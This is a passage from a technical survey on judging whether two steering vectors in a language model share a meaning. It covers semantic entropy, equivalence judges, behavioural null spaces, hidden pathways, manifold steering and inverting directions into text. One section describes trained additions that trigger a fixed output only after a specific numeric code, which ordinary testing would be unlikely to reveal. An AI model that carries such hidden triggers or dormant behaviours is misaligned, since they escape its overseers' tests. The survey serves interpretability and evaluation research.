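The problem with paraphrases remains, because a comparison of continuations token by token treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find questions that a model answers arbitrarily. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy of a question $x$ is then

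$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. If a model names the capital of France as "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "France's capital is Paris" twice and "Madrid" once, the entropy over wordings is 1.28. Over the two meanings, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is only 0.33.

Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in 79% of comparisons across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, compared with 69% for entropy that ignores whether answers share a meaning. Semantic entropy works less well when a model is consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports only 58% on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

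Semantic entropy alone can't compare two vectors, because it measures only how much the answers vary. A vector that always leads to "Paris" and one that always leads to "Madrid" both have an entropy of zero. The same limitation applies to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which trains simple predictors to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations. To compare vectors, an experimenter could insert each into the same prompt, sample answers from both, group all the answers together, and calculate

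$$\tfrac12 \sum_c |P_A(c) - P_B(c)|$$

If vector A leads to Paris nine times and Madrid once, and vector B leads to Paris eight times and Madrid twice, the difference between their answer distributions is 0.1, even if no two answers are worded the same. Comparing answers by meaning is the best available way to handle paraphrases. But the questions about the French capital and the Olympics still count as equivalent, because their answers have the same meaning.

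The comparison also needs a judge that decides which answers mean the same. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common judges on 1,000 pairs of answers of each kind:

| Judge | Example of a pair | Same meaning? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
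| Activations of a language model | "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." | No | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris" | Yes | 0.27 |

The second row shows that activations can be very similar for contradictory statements. The score of 0.87 may partly reflect a component that all activations share, just as token vectors in GPT-J share one.

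Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question together with each answer. It improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings. The question determines which differences between answers matter. Farquhar and colleagues' judge separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as launch dates for a television service, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. The two are equivalent as answers to a question about the year, but not to one about the day.

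Newer judges still make mistakes. *Anchor and Check* (2026) describes an audit of 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% for language models that group short factual answers, with most errors on long-winded refusals. According to *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026), errors that depend on which two meanings the judge compares can make semantic entropy harder to estimate, even if researchers know how often the errors occur.

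Small samples also miss rare meanings. Ten answers have a 60% chance of missing a meaning with a probability of 5%. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate the number of meanings with methods that ecologists use to count unseen species. In the simplest one, $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups, $f_1$ of which contain a single answer, and the estimate is

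$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

If ten answers fall into four groups by meaning, and two of those groups have one answer each, the estimated total is five meanings, so the sample has probably missed one. Two vectors can therefore lead to the same meanings in ten answers each and still differ in the rarer meanings.

### Shifts that have no effect

Grant and colleagues give a formal definition of a change that makes no difference. Let $\psi$ be the computation from an activation to the output, and let $X$ be a set of activations. The behavioural null space is the set of shifts

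$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}$$

The toy model shows that this set depends on $X$. Its next-token distribution depends only on $h_1^2 - 2h_2$. If $X$ contains only (2, 1), the null space includes every shift from that point to another point on the parabola, such as (−4, 0), which moves it to (−2, 1). If $X$ also contains (3, 1), that shift moves (3, 1) to (−1, 1) and changes the prediction from "quiet" to "dark". Only the zero shift preserves the distribution at both points. Adding activations to $X$ can only remove shifts from the null space.

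Grant and colleagues consider changes within the null space harmless for many purposes, even if no text produces the resulting activations. In the simplest case, the change adds a vector $v$ to the activation $h$, and the next matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero, so $W(h + v) = Wh$. In another case, later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive. Replacing 0.2 with 5 then doesn't change the output, even if no text produces 5 alongside the activation's other values.

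Whether such a change is harmless depends on what the experimenter wants to show. Replacing 0.2 with 5 doesn't undermine the claim that this coordinate's sign controls the output, but it could undermine a claim about an intermediate layer where the two values have different effects.

### The same output by a different route

Two vectors can also produce the same output through different parts of the network. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons that receive an activation of four coordinates:

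$$n_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$n_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \qquad n_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network predicts class A if their sum is positive. There are two natural activations for class A and two for class B. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Steering a class B activation by this difference changes the prediction to A:

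| Activation | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The steered activation gives the same sum as a natural class A activation, but through $n_3$, which no natural activation switches on. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that steering had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

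The hidden pathway can also affect behaviour in other contexts. It produced the vector (0, 0, 0.5, 0) from the section on definitions, which gave class A in one context and class C in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. For a set of tested contexts $C_1$ within a larger set $C$, dormant changes are the shifts in

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X, C_1) \setminus \mathcal{N}(\psi, X, C)$$

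that is, those with no effect in the tested contexts but some effect elsewhere.

If two vectors gave the same outputs in every context through different internal computations, they would still have the same meaning under line 3. Someone who thinks that meaning includes a vector's role inside the model would disagree. The choice matters in practice because further training could change one computation but not the other, and the vectors would then have different effects.

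### What a finite set of tests can establish

If two vectors have the same effect in 1,000 randomly sampled contexts, we can be 95% confident that their effects differ in less than 0.3% of the contexts we sampled from, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. But the sample doesn't rule out large differences in rare contexts, or support any conclusion about other kinds of text.

Differences that appear only on rare inputs are easy to create. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to a language model. Some of these make the model write a fixed list of words after a particular three-digit code, such as 864. They took effect in 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and in 0.1% of prompts with other codes. A test on ordinary text would be unlikely to reveal them.

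Line 2 therefore usually holds only for the outputs and contexts tested, but it has been proved in a few cases, such as the uniform shift in GPT-2. The original and shifted activations in that case have the same meaning under Liu and colleagues' definition, extended to vectors. Without a proof, agreement in tests only makes a shared meaning more plausible.

### Paths along real activations

Keeping inserted vectors close to activations from real text can reduce the risk of hidden pathways. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per weekday, and fitted a smooth curve through the points. The curve formed a loop with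 the days in order. The model's output distributions also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

The researchers then moved from one day's point to another, either along the curve or in a straight line, and patched in 50 points from each path. Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any nearby day.

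To measure how natural an output distribution $p$ was, they calculated its distance to the nearest distribution $q$ on the output curve:

$$-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

Suppose $q$ gives Wednesday 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each. A distribution that gives Wednesday 0.8 and Sunday 0.2 has the same top answer, but its distance from $q$ is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. The table gives the total distance along each path, averaged over pairs of start and end points:

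| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

In a reverse test, the researchers searched for activations that would produce the outputs along the output curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.47 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42. But the search covered only 32 dimensions, chosen from those where the activations varied most, so it couldn't find equivalent vectors outside those dimensions.

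This is good evidence that the shape of the activation curve affects the model's answers. It doesn't show that two vectors share a meaning, because the method assumes this. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" are different questions, but the method averages their activations together because both answers are Wednesday. The outputs cover only the possible answers and one category for all other tokens, so the experiment can't detect whether an activation also contains the starting day. An average also may not act like the activations that went into it. In Grant and colleagues' network, the average of the two natural class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of zero and so isn't class A.

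### Turning directions into text

De Schamphelaere and colleagues take a more direct approach, in which a model writes text to match a vector. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to receive a direction $v$ from the residual stream and write a text $x$ that produces a similar direction in the original model. The score of a text is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$ in layer 42. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and existing texts, and then from the scores of its own texts through reinforcement learning. Anyone can check a text's score by running the original model on it.

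For activations from new passages, the average cosine similarity after subtracting the average activation was 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64. The best match in 10 million tokens of web text reached only 0.60. The generated texts often differ in content from the originals. One passage mentioned a telegram, a ration book and a missing photograph, but not the war they implied. The model turned that passage's activation into a text about a man who hadn't come back from the war and whose coat was still in the closet.

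The texts do show what a direction is broadly about. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave a judge eight texts for each of 334 steering vectors, it picked the right concept from ten options 95.8% of the time. If two vectors lead to similar texts, they probably share a theme.

Sharing a theme is much weaker than sharing a meaning, and even a high cosine similarity doesn't show that the text's activation has the same effect as the target. At a similarity of 0.87, the two centred vectors are still about 30° apart, and whether that difference changes the output depends on its direction. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, which can matter before the last layer, and a text can score highly by matching at a single token, whatever the rest of it is about.

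The texts also do not show everything that a direction responds to. In a test on directions from a sparse autoencoder, descriptions based on generated texts covered 38% of the real passages that activated a direction, while descriptions based on real passages covered 71%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to the generated texts being too alike. Two vectors could therefore lead to similar texts but respond to different passages.

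The method would be more useful for finding tests than for replacing them. An experimenter could patch the activation from a generated text into the original passage and compare the next-token distributions to test whether the two activations lie in the same equivalence region. Texts generated for the difference between two vectors could also suggest contexts in which the vectors have different effects.
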